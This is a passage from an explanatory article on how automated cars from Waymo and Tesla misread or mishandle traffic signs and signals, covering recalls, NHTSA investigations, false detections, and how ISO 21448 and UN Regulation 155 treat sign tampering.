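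The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had been obeying an officer until something briefly blocked the officer from view. The car apparently did not retain the instruction. Several of the production cars that Wang and colleagues tested kept a speed limit in memory through a much longer gap, but a hand signal is harder to store safely because the officer may change it while out of view. Waymo completed an update for this fault on 6 November.

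### Teslas that stopped and then drove on

In February 2023, Tesla recalled cars over the beta version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and responds to signs and signals under the driver's supervision. The cars could enter a junction with a stop sign without stopping completely, go straight on from a turn-only lane, or respond inadequately to changes in the posted speed limit. Tesla's recall report linked the speed problem to detected speed limit signs and to the margin above the limit that drivers could set. This suggests that the cars often read the sign but responded badly, though it doesn't rule out misreadings.

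In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to disable a function that let them roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph when they detected nobody else nearby. The cars recognised the stop signs, but Tesla had programmed them to break the law by not stopping fully.

The largest investigation, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), began in October 2025 and covers nearly 2.9 million Teslas. It mainly concerns cars running red lights and entering lanes meant for oncoming traffic. Six crashes happened after a Tesla entered a junction against a red light, and four of them caused injuries. At least some of the cars had first come to a complete stop, so they probably had detected the light on the approach. However, other drivers complained that the car had detected or displayed the wrong signal, which would be a recognition error.

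Signs play a smaller part in the reports, some of which describe cars that tried to turn onto a road in the wrong direction despite wrong-way signs. NHTSA's summary doesn't establish whether the software missed, misread or ignored these signs, and it doesn't connect any of the 23 injuries to a misread sign.

By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and 4 media reports. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline had to include how the system classified signals and wrong-way signs, whether it was right, whether its reading conflicted with the map, and what manoeuvre it planned. Those answers would show whether the system misread a signal or sign, or read it correctly and responded wrongly, but they have not become public. Tesla received five more weeks to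 reply, according to LexisNexis' *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. The investigation was one of three federal inquiries into FSD under way in March 2026, according to Electrek.

More recently, a petitioner alleged that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed posted limits in active school zones, and supplied three videos as evidence. NHTSA opened a review on 9 October 2026 (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). A school-zone limit usually applies only at certain hours or while lights flash, so a car can read the number correctly and still wrongly decide that the limit isn't in force.

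### Ordinary objects mistaken for signs

Cars also detect traffic signs where there are none, even without a deliberate attack. In 2020, Burger King based an advertisement on a Tesla owner's video of the car mistaking a Burger King sign for a stop sign. Another Tesla owner later traced repeated braking at one spot to a billboard that showed an officer holding up a stop sign. The evidence for both cases comes from the drivers' own videos, and neither led to a known injury.

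Signs on vehicles cause confusion more regularly. French law requires heavy lorries to display their own maximum speeds on the back, and the camera system in a car behind can misread such a number as the road's speed limit. The lottery advertisements in the *bAdvertisement* tests caused the same kind of error. No regulator appears to publish a count of these errors.

### Whether anybody has attacked a car in traffic

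No regulator, car maker or police force appears to have confirmed a malicious adversarial attack on sign recognition on a public road. Jason Carr's stop sign T-shirt comes closest, but he wore it openly, for a video. The other successful attacks were by researchers testing their own or borrowed cars.

The simplest explanation is that such attacks are very rare. Somebody who wants to cause a crash at a junction can remove the stop sign, which also affects human drivers and requires no knowledge of neural networks. But a few attacks could have happened without leaving a recognisable record.

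In the United States, a standing order requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance, so a misread sign that causes no crash doesn't normally appear in the reports. The school bus cases are an exception. Unlike ordinary roadside signs, the bus in the January incident had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, and the district could give investigators the video.

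Even after a crash, investigators would have to look specifically for tampering. NHTSA's list of items for Tesla's crash timelines includes the software's reading of a sign, but not the sign's physical condition. Waymo had to describe the relevant traffic control devices, which comes closer to covering their condition. A road crew may also clean off the stickers as vandalism before anyone asks about them.

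The carmaker usually controls any video the car stored. An engineer who found odd marks on a misread sign in that video would still have to show that the marks caused the error, for instance by removing them digitally and rerunning the same software. Proving intent would be even harder, because graffiti and dirt can also cause misreadings.

Repeated errors at one location would be the best clue that a sign had been tampered with. NHTSA found that several of the Tesla red-light incidents had happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since taken action there. Nothing suggests tampering in Joppa, but a patch on a sign would probably produce a similar cluster, though an attack on a single passing car would not. A manufacturer could notice such a cluster by mapping its cars' errors.

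### A road condition or a cyber threat

Separate rules for car makers cover unusual signs and attackers. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a car's design can't handle a situation, even though nothing in the car has broken. A typical example is a camera that works as intended but misreads a faded sign. In the standard's terms, the fading is a "triggering condition".

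A carmaker that follows ISO 21448 must look for such conditions and estimate the risk they create. If the risk is too high, it must improve the function or restrict where the function operates. It then tests the car in known hazardous situations, searches for unknown ones through road tests and simulation, and keeps watching for problems after the car goes on sale. Stickers and graffiti are foreseeable on any road, so a careful carmaker would include them in this analysis.

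But the standard excludes cybersecurity threats, and its approach suits accidents better than attacks. The manufacturer has to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low, and this risk depends partly on how often a triggering condition occurs. If one sign in 100,000 carries a harmful pattern, a test fleet that passes 100,000 randomly chosen signs has a 37% chance of never encountering it. An attacker who knows the pattern can put it on the sign where a misreading would be most dangerous.

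UN Regulation 155 covers deliberate attacks on vehicles, and makers must comply with it to get new vehicles approved in the European Union and other places that apply it. The maker must run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type, reduce them in proportion and test whether the measures work. It must also monitor for attacks on vehicles already on the road and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The vehicle must provide data for analysing attempted or successful attacks, which an inquiry into a tampered sign would need.

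It is less clear whether the regulation covers a sticker on a sign. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker alters nothing in the car. The threats listed in its annex mostly concern hacked servers, false messages, software updates and the vehicle's own data, and do not include altered road signs. But manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", and after years of published attacks it would be hard to argue that this risk is irrelevant.

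A manufacturer could therefore leave sign attacks out of its ISO 21448 work because they are deliberate, and out of its cybersecurity work because nobody touches the car's electronics. A sensible approval authority would ask whether the ISO 21448 team or the cybersecurity team is responsible for them. In the United States, where all the Waymo and Tesla cases above took place, no authority asks this before a car goes on sale, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles and UN Regulation 155 does not apply.
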